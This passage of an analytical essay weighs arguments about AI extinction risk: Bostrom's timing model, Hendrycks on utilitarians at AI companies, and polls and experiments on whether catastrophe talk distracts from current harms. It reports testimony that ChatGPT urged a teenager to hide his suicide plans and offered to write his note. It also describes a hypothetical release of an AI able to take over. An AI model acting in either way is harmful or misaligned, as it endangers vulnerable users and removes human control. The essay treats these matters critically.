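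People disagree about how much risk the benefits of AI would justify. Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because if every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would stop almost any large project, since one person could veto it. He would prefer elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed. Some people reply that delay would also lead to deaths, because AI could help cure diseases.

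### Longtermism as a political target

In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres group longtermism with transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism and effective altruism under the acronym TESCREAL. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share people and ideas, including some ideas rooted in eugenics, and that they drive the race to build superhuman AI. They also argue that longtermism permits the neglect of living people, because the suffering of a few million today can seem negligible if 10^16 lives are at stake.

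Some longtermist writing supports this charge. In an early draft of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill suggested that when evaluating an action we could often, at first, ignore its effects over the next hundred or even thousand years. They dropped the passage from a later version. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, Nick Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country might matter substantially more than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries have more influence on the future.

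A longtermist can reply that work on the far future, such as preventing a pandemic, often helps people alive today too. Curran answers that longtermists would still justify such work mainly by its value in the far future, and would treat the people who need help now as a secondary reason. This is a strong criticism of longtermist reasoning, but we can't learn from longtermists' philosophy whether they have in fact neglected living people.

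Torres has kept up the campaign since Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, said that "TESCREAL folks" seemed to have coordinated publicity for the resignation. After the US midterm elections, Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, announced plans for an anti-TESCREAL institute that would try to influence young progressives entering Congress. Torres thinks killing everyone would be the worst possible catastrophe because of the deaths and suffering involved, but finds the scenarios in which AI does this unconvincing.

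### Hendrycks on utilitarians in AI companies

The day after Coxon resigned, Dan Hendrycks made a different argument against utilitarianism in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026). He worries that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of greater total welfare.

Utilitarians who want to maximise total wellbeing do not care which species has it. If AI systems can have experiences, and can turn electricity into happiness more efficiently than people turn food into it, the greatest total might come from giving nearly all resources to AI. Hendrycks cites a paper in which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call such systems "super-beneficiaries" and discuss a compromise that would give AI 99.99% of resources and people 0.01%. Hendrycks thinks this shows that utilitarians would choose AI over people if they could not have both.

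He says that perhaps none of the people he has in mind would endorse extinction, but he worries about what they would do if human survival and total welfare conflicted. Suppose voters decided to limit the power of AI and keep people in charge. A utilitarian who thought this would deprive future AI systems of an enormous amount of happiness might be tempted to release a system that could take over, even though nobody could guarantee that people would survive.

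If Hendrycks is right, the reasoning that makes human extinction seem astronomically bad could also make it acceptable. On Bostrom's calculation, nearly all the value at stake lies in the distant future. If that value depends only on how many happy beings there are, replacing humans with contented machines might lose very little of it. Someone who objects to extinction because it would kill the people alive today couldn't accept that replacement so easily.

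Hendrycks has less evidence about what people in the industry believe. He lists friendships, marriages and past connections with effective altruism among senior staff, especially at Anthropic, but these ties don't show that the people involved share a moral theory. He also cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, though this is Critch's impression rather than a survey result.

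In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, an online discussion among effective altruists, one commenter complained that Hendrycks assumes impartial utilitarianism must be wrong because it leads to a conclusion he dislikes. The commenter argued that impartiality would also have required slave owners to free their slaves, a conclusion they would have disliked too. The same person found effective altruists almost obsessively concerned about extinction, and pointed out that a utilitarian might want people to stay in control because AI may have no wellbeing. Another wrote that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue its own arbitrary goals, which need not include anyone's happiness, so even someone who wanted AI to replace us would first have to solve alignment.

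The first reply is right that Hendrycks offers no argument against impartiality itself. But rejecting a theory because of its implications is normal in moral philosophy, and Scanlon does the same with his example of the technician. The slavery example does show that disliking a conclusion is not enough to reject the theory behind it, since the dislike may have a selfish motive, and we all have such a motive when the question is whether machines should replace us.

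Hendrycks's own alternative, Eigenism, has difficulties too. Under it, people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. A commenter objected that this could justify sexism and racism, since people may feel closer to others of their own sex or race. The same commenter said that a table in the Eigenism paper gives the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined.

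The political part of Hendrycks's case doesn't depend on Eigenism, or on impartiality being wrong. Even someone who thinks utilitarianism is probably true can agree that a few employees should not risk everyone's lives based on a theory that most people reject. Hendrycks calls utilitarians inside AI companies an "insider threat" and suggests that the US government might block their influence once AI research is largely automated. This remedy is more troubling, because the government would have to investigate people's moral beliefs, including those of employees who had done nothing wrong.

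Hendrycks is one of the best-known campaigners on extinction risk and directs the Center for AI Safety, which released the one-sentence statement in 2023. He quotes Torres on longtermism with apparent approval, although Torres thinks the danger Hendrycks campaigns against is improbable.

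## How are individual deaths used in public argument?

Philosophers ask whether one death can outweigh a benefit to billions, but people who want to change a law or a company's plans more often describe a death without weighing it against other harms or benefits. Parents who want stricter rules for chatbots do this, as do investors who want faster AI progress and campaigners who want to stop it.

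### Testimony about a son

On 16 September 2025, three parents told a US Senate subcommittee about the harm they believed chatbots had done to their children. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the session US lawmakers' first major hearing on the safety of AI chatbots.

In *Written Testimony* (Raine, 2025), Matthew Raine, whose family is suing OpenAI, describes his 16-year-old son Adam as a prankster who read a great deal and hated losing games to his younger sister. He then says that Adam "could be anyone's child" and that thousands of other teenagers could be in similar danger. He ends by asking OpenAI to either guarantee that ChatGPT is safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model Adam used.

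One case is enough to disprove a claim that something never happens. According to Raine, ChatGPT told Adam not to let his parents discover his plans and offered to write his suicide note. If the chat logs confirm this, OpenAI's safeguards failed, whether or not Adam would have died anyway. But we can't estimate from one case how often they fail.

To show the scale of the problem, Raine cited Sam Altman's estimate that 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide and then kill themselves. Altman got this figure by taking a tenth of the world's suicides, because about a tenth of the world's people used ChatGPT. So the figure suggests how many people a better chatbot might help, but it isn't evidence that ChatGPT is dangerous.

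One case is also not enough to justify the request for a guarantee. Makers of cars and antidepressants cannot promise that their products will never harm anyone, and regulators usually weigh the harm such products do against their benefits. Raine's complaint about secrecy is better supported. He told the senators that when OpenAI's systems flag a user for self-harm and the user then disappears, the company tells neither parents nor regulators, and that his family learned the truth by chance. He wrote in *Questions for the Record* (Raine, 2025), his answers to questions after the hearing, that transparency and accountability "must be the rule". The family's chance discovery is a good reason to require companies to report such cases, because otherwise nobody can find out how many there are.

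A single death is the right thing to argue about in court, where lawyers can also demand a company's internal documents. Megan Garcia said of Character.AI that "the goal was never safety", according to the CADE Project's *Parents tell congress AI chatbots put children at risk*. Nobody can infer the company's goals from her son's death, but its internal emails might contain evidence of them. No jury will weigh that evidence in her case because she has agreed to settle.

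The office of Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, headed its summary, *ICYMI* (2025), with the words "Every Parent's Worst Nightmare". A few days later, in *Chatbots Are Hurting Kids. Here's What We Can Do* (2025), the columnist Lisa Jarvis wrote that Adam's death and similar stories had "shaken us all awake". A harm that every parent fears can happen to very few children. Rarity wouldn't make it unimportant, but a legislator choosing between this problem and another would need to know how many children it affects.

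### Patients who die while they wait

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Marc Andreessen (2023) uses deaths to argue for fewer restrictions on AI. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called it "a form of murder" when people die because someone prevented the AI that would have saved them. He thinks AI can fix many causes of death, including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war.

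He is partly right. If driverless cars would prevent 2,000 American road deaths a year, a rule that delays them for a year without making them safer would result in about 2,000 more deaths.

Andreessen's claim that any slowing of AI will cause deaths is false, because delay can also prevent them. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide because she wanted better evidence that it was safe. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects, and in other countries it killed or disabled thousands of babies. Whether slowing an AI system causes deaths likewise depends on what the system does and how people use the extra time. Fortune (2023) asked in reply whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine, and what Andreessen made of the lives that AI could "just as theoretically end".

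Murder also requires an intention to kill, and a regulator who asks for another year of tests is trying to prevent deaths. If failing to save people were murder, any investor who bought shares instead of malaria nets would also be guilty of it.

### Bostrom's break-even

Nick Bostrom makes a more careful version of the argument. In an earlier paper, "Astronomical Waste", he concluded that a utilitarian should accept millions of years of delay for a small cut in existential risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves out future generations and asks what would be best for people alive today, of whom about 170,000 die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who may die on the operating table but will die fairly soon without the operation.

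The idea appeared before the paper in *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, which said that the person-affecting view "favors speed". In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who wanted to survive should accept even more.

Bostrom's simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, so the average remaining life is 1 / 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If it fails, which happens with probability x, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy when

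(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so x must be below 1 − 40 / 1,400, or about 97%.

A person who cared only about expected lifespan would therefore accept a 97% chance of immediate death. The arithmetic is correct, but Bostrom does not recommend acting on it and says his analysis implies no particular policy. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he picked 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily", to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

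### How much depends on the assumed lifespan?

The argument doesn't require anyone to live for centuries. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit on acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 33%. A gain of only four and a half years would be enough to justify a risk of 10%, which is close to Evan Hubinger's estimate.

The argument depends on most people getting the longer life, and the formula assumes this is certain if AI doesn't kill everyone. If the chance were only 1%, and people otherwise lived as long as before, survivors would have 53.6 years left on average, and the highest justifiable risk would be 25%. One reader in the online discussion asked what would happen if only billionaires got the treatment. Since there are about 3,000 billionaires, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours, which would justify a risk of about one in 80,000.

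People may also care less about years far in the future, so some of Bostrom's later calculations discount future years by 3% a year. By his equations, 40 expected years are then worth about 18 and 1,400 about 33, which lowers the limit to 44%. He also accepts that few people would toss a coin to double their remaining lifespan if tails meant immediate death.

### The gain from waiting

The 97% figure leaves out a third choice, building superintelligence later, when it is safer. Bostrom devotes most of the paper to this. Suppose the risk is 50% today and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Launching now gives a life expectancy of 700 years. Waiting 9.4 years, the best delay under his equations, lowers the risk to about 19% and raises life expectancy, measured from today, to about 910 years. About a fifth of people die before the launch in this model, but the rest have much better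 odds of surviving it. Even someone who cared only about living longer would therefore choose to wait, although an immediate launch easily passes the 97% test. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is only eight months, and if it starts at 5%, there is no reason to wait.

These waits are probably too short. Bostrom gives people an average of 40 more years by assuming that everyone has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the population. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so a short delay causes far fewer deaths than the model implies. In the example that starts at a 50% risk, using realistic death rates lengthens the wait to roughly 15 to 20 years and leaves a risk of 6% to 10%. This assumes that safety research continues at the same pace, which isn't guaranteed.

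A little concern for future generations has a similar effect. One reader reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With an initial risk of 20%, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years.

### Who agreed to the operation?

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, which a surgeon needs from a patient. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and suspects that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Neither he nor Bostrom cites a survey on this. In the online discussion, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit raised a related objection, that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that working out the consequences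 of a choice can be useful no matter who makes it.

This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the comparison with surgery still fails, because a launch would expose people with very different interests to the same risk. Bostrom notes that the old and the ill would gain from an early launch, while the young and healthy can wait. If a grandfather with heart failure chose an early launch, his ten-year-old granddaughter would have to take the risk too.

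Another reader objected that delaying a cure withholds a benefit, whereas a failed launch kills people who would otherwise have lived. This distinction matters in criminal law and to most people, who think it is worse to poison a stranger than to fail to send medicine. Someone who only counts deaths will not care about it.

### The listener's own death

Yudkowsky and Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. Campaigners against extinction also talk about the deaths of living people, but to argue for stopping AI development. In an essay for Time in March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote about the grief of seeing your daughter lose her first tooth and thinking "she's not going to get a chance to grow up". Häggström, who gives his age as 58, writes that whether he reaches 65 or dies in an AI apocalypse first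 depends more on Dario Amodei than on almost anyone else.

This way of stating the risk is valid for extinction because everyone would die. A 10% chance that AI causes extinction within ten years means any given person has at least a 10% chance of dying in that time. An American aged 30 has about a 2% chance of dying from any cause in the next ten years, which shows how alarming Hubinger's estimate is.

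However, restating the number provides no new evidence for it. People who trust the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, whose median was 2% for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050, will calculate a much lower personal risk. If such a catastrophe killed only slightly more than a tenth, the average person's chance of dying in it would be about 0.2%. Yudkowsky's sentence about his reader's daughter contains no probability. He is close to certain of the outcome, but for a reader who is not, "she might not" would be more accurate than "she's not going to".

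In Raine's argument, the victim and the death are known, and the dispute is about the cause. The patients in Andreessen's argument will die, but nobody knows who they are or whether AI would have saved them. Yudkowsky's reader knows which child he means, but not whether she is in danger.

### One victim or millions

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people would send money to save a six-year-old girl who needed an operation, but few would be upset if slightly more patients died because hospitals were underfunded. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect, meaning that people do more to help a known individual than to help people they know only as a number.

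In 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic published the best-known experiments on whether people give more to one identified victim than in response to statistics about many. They paid people $5 to fill in a survey, then asked them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some participants saw a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and read about her. Others read statistics about hunger affecting millions of people in Africa. In one experiment, participants gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia and $1.14 after reading the statistics. Those who were shown both gave $1.43, so the statistics appeared to weaken the appeal of the girl's story.

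Later research found a much smaller effect. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 tests in a 2016 meta-analysis and found an average correlation of 0.05 between seeing an identified victim and being willing to help, which is a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen person who had seen an identified victim would be more willing to help than a randomly chosen person who had not about 53% of the time. The effect was stronger when the appeal included a photograph of a poor child who was not to blame for the problem.

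In 2023 Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman reported a replication of the Rokia experiments with 1,004 Americans, several times as many as in the originals. They found no effect. Their participants gave away imaginary money, which could explain some of the difference, but the original result now looks unreliable.

The identifiable victim effect is therefore a weak explanation for the attention Adam Raine's death received. The experiments also differed from his case because donors could still help Rokia, whereas Adam had already died. The senators heard quotations from his conversations with ChatGPT, and people may have responded to that evidence as well as to his name and face.

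Slovic has also argued that people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims, and may even fade as it rises, which he calls psychic numbing. In a 1997 study, David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and two colleagues asked how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 if the disease threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 if it threatened 290,000. This implies that a life is worth $1,111 in the first case and $100 in the second. If people responded to AI risk in a similar way, eight billion deaths would seem to them only slightly worse than eight million.

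### Do people think extinction is uniquely bad?

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tried a version of Parfit's comparison on the public. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people as worse, and one that kills everyone as worst. The researchers then asked these participants whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. The first difference is four times as large in number of deaths, so someone who chooses the second thinks extinction is uniquely bad for some reason beyond the extra deaths.

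The researchers randomly assigned other participants to altered versions of the question. In one version the victims were zebras, and in another people became unable to have children instead of dying. In a third, the researchers asked participants to consider the long-term consequences, including the long future humanity could have if it survived. In a fourth, they told participants that this future would be better than today in every conceivable way. The samples included 1,251 British adults, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students.

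| Version of the question | British adults who found extinction uniquely bad | US adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| People become unable to have children | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| People die, with a reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| People die, and survivors would have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

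Schubert and colleagues conclude that people mostly think about the immediate victims and neglect what would come afterwards. The rise from 23% to 50% after a short reminder supports this, although participants may also have taken the reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers expected. The sterilisation result is weaker evidence, because the increase among Americans was not statistically significant.

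If most people think first about the victims, campaigners have a reason to mention a listener's daughter instead of 10^16 future lives. They may also just be describing what frightens them. Häggström says he cares about future generations, but he gives his 65th birthday as the example from his own life.

### Priorities that change with the question

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked how important people think it is to prevent extinction from any cause. In a sample of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that it should be society's very highest priority. But when 251 other Americans ranked eight issues, they put preventing extinction behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. It came ahead of only transport and car crashes. A third sample compared it with five present-day issues,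 one at a time, on a scale from −3 to +3, and slightly favoured preventing extinction, by an average of 0.54 points.

The third sample also took part in an experiment with 1,000 participants. Half of them first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. This lowered the median probability at which they would make human extinction the top priority from 20% to 9.5%. Yet their average rating rose only from 0.54 to 0.64, a difference of 0.07 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching people to multiply probabilities by consequences, and this didn't change their priorities either.

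These findings help explain why a large expected death toll may fail to persuade people, but they can't show that those people are wrong. Someone who puts health care ahead of extinction may be numb to eight billion deaths, or may think that a government knows how to improve hospitals but not how to make superintelligence safe. The majority view in these experiments also can't settle which harm matters more, because it changes with the wording.

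Psychologists can show that people are inconsistent. The participants who in effect valued a life at $1,111 for one disease and $100 for another probably had no good reason for the difference. But they could become consistent by raising the second figure or lowering the first, and the experiment gives them no reason to prefer either correction.

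## Does talk of catastrophe draw attention away from current harms?

In its simplest form, the distraction claim is that time spent on catastrophic risk can't be spent on current harms. A Senate subcommittee that spends an afternoon on the chance of extinction, for example, can't use that afternoon to hear from parents like Matthew Raine. A committee of Britain's House of Lords made a version of this claim when it said that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

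Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 revived the claim that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from current harms. Ball (2026) made it within a week in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. Marcus (2026) wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that AI was already causing harm and that a constant focus on the end of the world had made the situation worse. In November, Mollick told Mills that if the panic centers on AI killing everyone, people won't be able to talk about anything else.

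### What would count as distraction?

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument behind such remarks. According to this argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves, helps companies turn public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. The conclusion is that talk with these effects distracts from the harm AI does today.

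For each supposed effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it leads anyone to neglect current harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than talk of existential risk does, because it would have attracted investors and alarmed safety researchers at the same time. They also doubt that companies consistently steer debate towards the future. In February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, the company's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline.

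They conclude that the claim is largely unsupported, though they concede there may be some trade-offs. This is a fair assessment of the critics' evidence. But the evidence they offer against the claim consists mostly of single examples, such as Gemini, so it doesn't show that the claim is false.

The distraction claim is hard to establish, partly because it is about what would have happened otherwise. Showing that current harms get too little attention is not enough, because those harms might have got just as little if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

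Calling talk of catastrophe a "distraction" also implies that catastrophic risk doesn't deserve the attention. Häggström points out that if existential risk is a ghost story, as Meredith Whittaker says, there is a strong case for moving resources away from it. If the risk is real, spending more on it could be right even if that left less for current harms. Evidence about where attention goes can't settle whether the risk is real.

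Talk of catastrophe could divert at least four things from current harms: public concern, press coverage, money and talent, and legislators' time. Evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

### A fixed pool or a growing one

Häggström describes two neighbouring fields, A and B, which together make up a larger field, C. Here A is work on catastrophic risk, B is work on current harms, and C is all systematic thinking about AI's consequences. If the attention available for C is fixed, whatever A gains, B loses. But warnings of catastrophe may also convince people that the whole subject is important, and then C grows. Since B is whatever part of C does not go to A,

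change in B = change in C − change in A.

In a hypothetical example, newspapers print 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 20 on catastrophe and 80 on current harms. Then a famous researcher resigns, and articles on catastrophe rise by 30, to 50. Articles on current harms fall to 50 if the total stays at 100, but rise to 90 if the total grows to 140. They stay at 80 if the total also grows by 30, to 130.

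If the total reaches 140, current harms get ten more articles than before, but their share of coverage falls from 80% to 64%. A critic who looks at the share and a defender who looks at the number of articles could therefore disagree about the same newspapers without either making a mistake.

Some resources are closer to a fixed pool than others. A committee has only so many days for hearings this year, and a researcher can't do two full-time jobs. Public concern has no obvious limit of this kind, because someone can become more worried about both biased software and extinction on the same day. Richards and colleagues argue that people and institutions have finite attention and copy each other in where they direct it. That is true, but the attention catastrophic risk gains could come from football or tax policy rather than from other problems with AI.

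### What warnings do to people's concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how talk of catastrophe affects public concern in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short opening text. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

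In February, participants rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various problems. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact. In May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

The table shows how reading the existential headlines changed the average rating. The P values in brackets give the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted them because they were testing so many hypotheses that some results would look significant by chance.

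| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (under 0.01) | Not measured | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | Not measured | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

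The warnings made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. Five of the six results for immediate harms are also increases, though only one is statistically significant. In the sixth, from May, people's rating of how significant immediate harms would be fell by 0.42 points, just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold.

That fall is the experiments' best evidence of distraction. It didn't recur in June, when more people took part, but the June result has a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so it doesn't rule out a fall of 0.1 or 0.2. The fall also may not show distraction, because someone who has just read about the end of humanity may rate a biased hiring program as less significant by comparison and still want the government to do just as much about it.

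Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is more accurate than their paper's title. The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, quotes Gilardi as saying that people are "much more worried" about present risks. Participants rated immediate harms as much more likely than existential ones, as one would expect for harms that are already happening, but they rated the impact of the two about equally.

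Arvind Narayanan, one of the best-known critics of extinction forecasts, said in response to the paper that he had been wrong to worry that talk of catastrophe would distract from current harms. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction in individual opinions, which the experiments measured, from distraction in the coalitions that lobby for policy, and thought neither kind had happened.

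The experiments can't support his second conclusion. Participants read five headlines and answered questions straight afterwards, so the results don't show how foundations set budgets or parliaments set agendas. The control group had also lived through a year of warnings before the study began. If those warnings had already made people care less about current harms, five more headlines might not have made a further difference. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the study as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

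El Louadi suggests that people may come to accept present harms as the "inevitable price" of averting an apocalypse. The ratings would also miss this kind of harm, because someone who felt this way could be as worried about surveillance as before but less willing to oppose it.

A smaller experiment from 2023, Friedrich's *are ai safety and ai ethics memtic rivals*, reported that students prompted to think about AI safety gave more support to solving problems in AI ethics. Students who were more concerned about one also tended to be more concerned about the other, though this could be because some people worry more in general. The experiment was a four-week course project, and students may not respond like other people.

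### Opinion before and after September 2026

Polls can show how public concern changed outside an experiment. Evan Hubinger's post alone had 37.2 million views on X by the time Marcus wrote about it. If warnings on this scale made people forget about everyday harms, polls later that month should have shown it.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. This is evidence that warnings of catastrophe did not draw much concern away from everyday harms. But other events between March and September, including new lawsuits against OpenAI, could have raised concern about daily life while the warnings lowered it.

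Other polls suggest that people are becoming more worried about AI in general. In June 2025, people in the United States and four European countries ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. By October 2026, Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change or running short of money, according to a Chapman University survey covered in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). The surveys used different questions and populations, so they are only weak evidence of a rise in worry, though such a rise would be consistent with Häggström's growing pool.

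Concern about extinction rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals after 2023 but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious in a poll of 18 to 21 September, compared with 29% of Republicans. If fear of extinction had replaced other worries among people on the left, we might expect a smaller gap between the parties. But "AI's risks" could include extinction, and attitudes to the government or to technology billionaires may explain both results.

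### How people rank the risks

When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% picked the more familiar danger, people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% picked AI agents acting on their own. These options often don't separate current harms from catastrophe, because the first would include a terrorist who used AI to make a pathogen.

Job loss usually ranks near the top of public concerns about AI. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reported in August 2026, before Coxon resigned, that being replaced at work was still the main fear. AI researchers also mostly name worries other than existential risk first. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 3% named existential risk.

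Concern about catastrophe looks more widespread in polls that don't make people choose between it and current harms. About two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most respondents said they worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. These findings don't contradict those from forced-choice polls, which record only each person's greater worry.

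### Which warnings make people act?

Worry doesn't always lead to action, and campaigners need people to sign petitions and contact politicians. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

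They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. Each message came up about three times per person on average. Because participants had to choose between messages, they couldn't give every message a high score.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of six.

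The method shows only how messages compare with each other. One theme has to come last even if all six persuade people, so the results don't show that warnings of extinction persuade no one. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly written message could lower its average. This happened to mental health, mostly because of one odd line about an AI therapist. And people who find a message compelling may never contact a politician. Focus group participants cared about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain, which casts some doubt on the winning theme.

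Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who take extinction seriously. They recommend talking about jobs and children because they hope public anger about these issues will produce laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. They note that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the 2023 letters and Britain's AI Safety Summit, until stories about chatbots and suicide spread in August 2025. If they are right, campaigners who talk mainly about extinction are missing a chance to get support for regulation of any kind. This would be a drawback of talking about catastrophe, but it differs from distraction because listeners would not have stopped caring about anything.

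### Press coverage

Talk of catastrophe is more likely to draw attention away from current harms in newspapers than in people's opinions, because journalists have limited space. The available studies don't measure this directly. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds that North American news about AI stresses caution more than innovation or collaboration, and that this is not typical of the rest of the world. But stories about deepfakes and stories about extinction could both be cautionary, so the finding doesn't show which kind is gaining coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) treats existential risk as a separate category of news coverage, but the category also includes war and cyber conflict caused by a loss of control, so a count of it would include more than stories about extinction.

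According to *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), OECD work found increasing coverage of synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and fraud, and disruption to jobs. Warnings of catastrophe also became common in these years, so they evidently didn't push current harms out of the news, though they might have slowed the growth in coverage. The OECD's data can't show whether they did, because it counts reports of incidents and so leaves out coverage of catastrophes that haven't happened.

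In the autumn of 2026, reporters covered the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting and the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI, even while Coxon's warning was still in the news. A researcher could test for distraction more thoroughly by counting articles about wrongful arrests, chatbot deaths and automated benefits in the same newspapers before and after 8 September. The researcher could also compare countries where Coxon's resignation was front-page news with countries where it was not. If articles on current harms fell only in the first group, that would be good evidence of distraction.

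Mollick has a more specific complaint about journalists. He told Mills he was shocked at how rarely workers and managers appear in stories about AI, and that "it's all tech people talk". Journalists could correct this without writing less about extinction, for example by asking nurses and warehouse staff how AI has affected their work.

### Money and talent

Marcus says that people who warn of doom are very good at raising money, "perhaps close to (if not over) a billion dollars by now". He gives no source for this. He also argues that each of their warnings enriches the leading AI companies by bringing in billions more from investors. This argument has the same weakness as the claim about hype, since investors had plenty of other reasons to buy into these companies.

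Even an accurate total of spending on AI safety wouldn't show that AI ethics had lost funding. Much of the safety money has come from donors connected with effective altruism, who might otherwise have given it to work on malaria or pandemics, not to groups that campaign against biased algorithms. Distraction is more likely where one funder supports both kinds of work from the same budget, or where a company decides what its safety staff work on.

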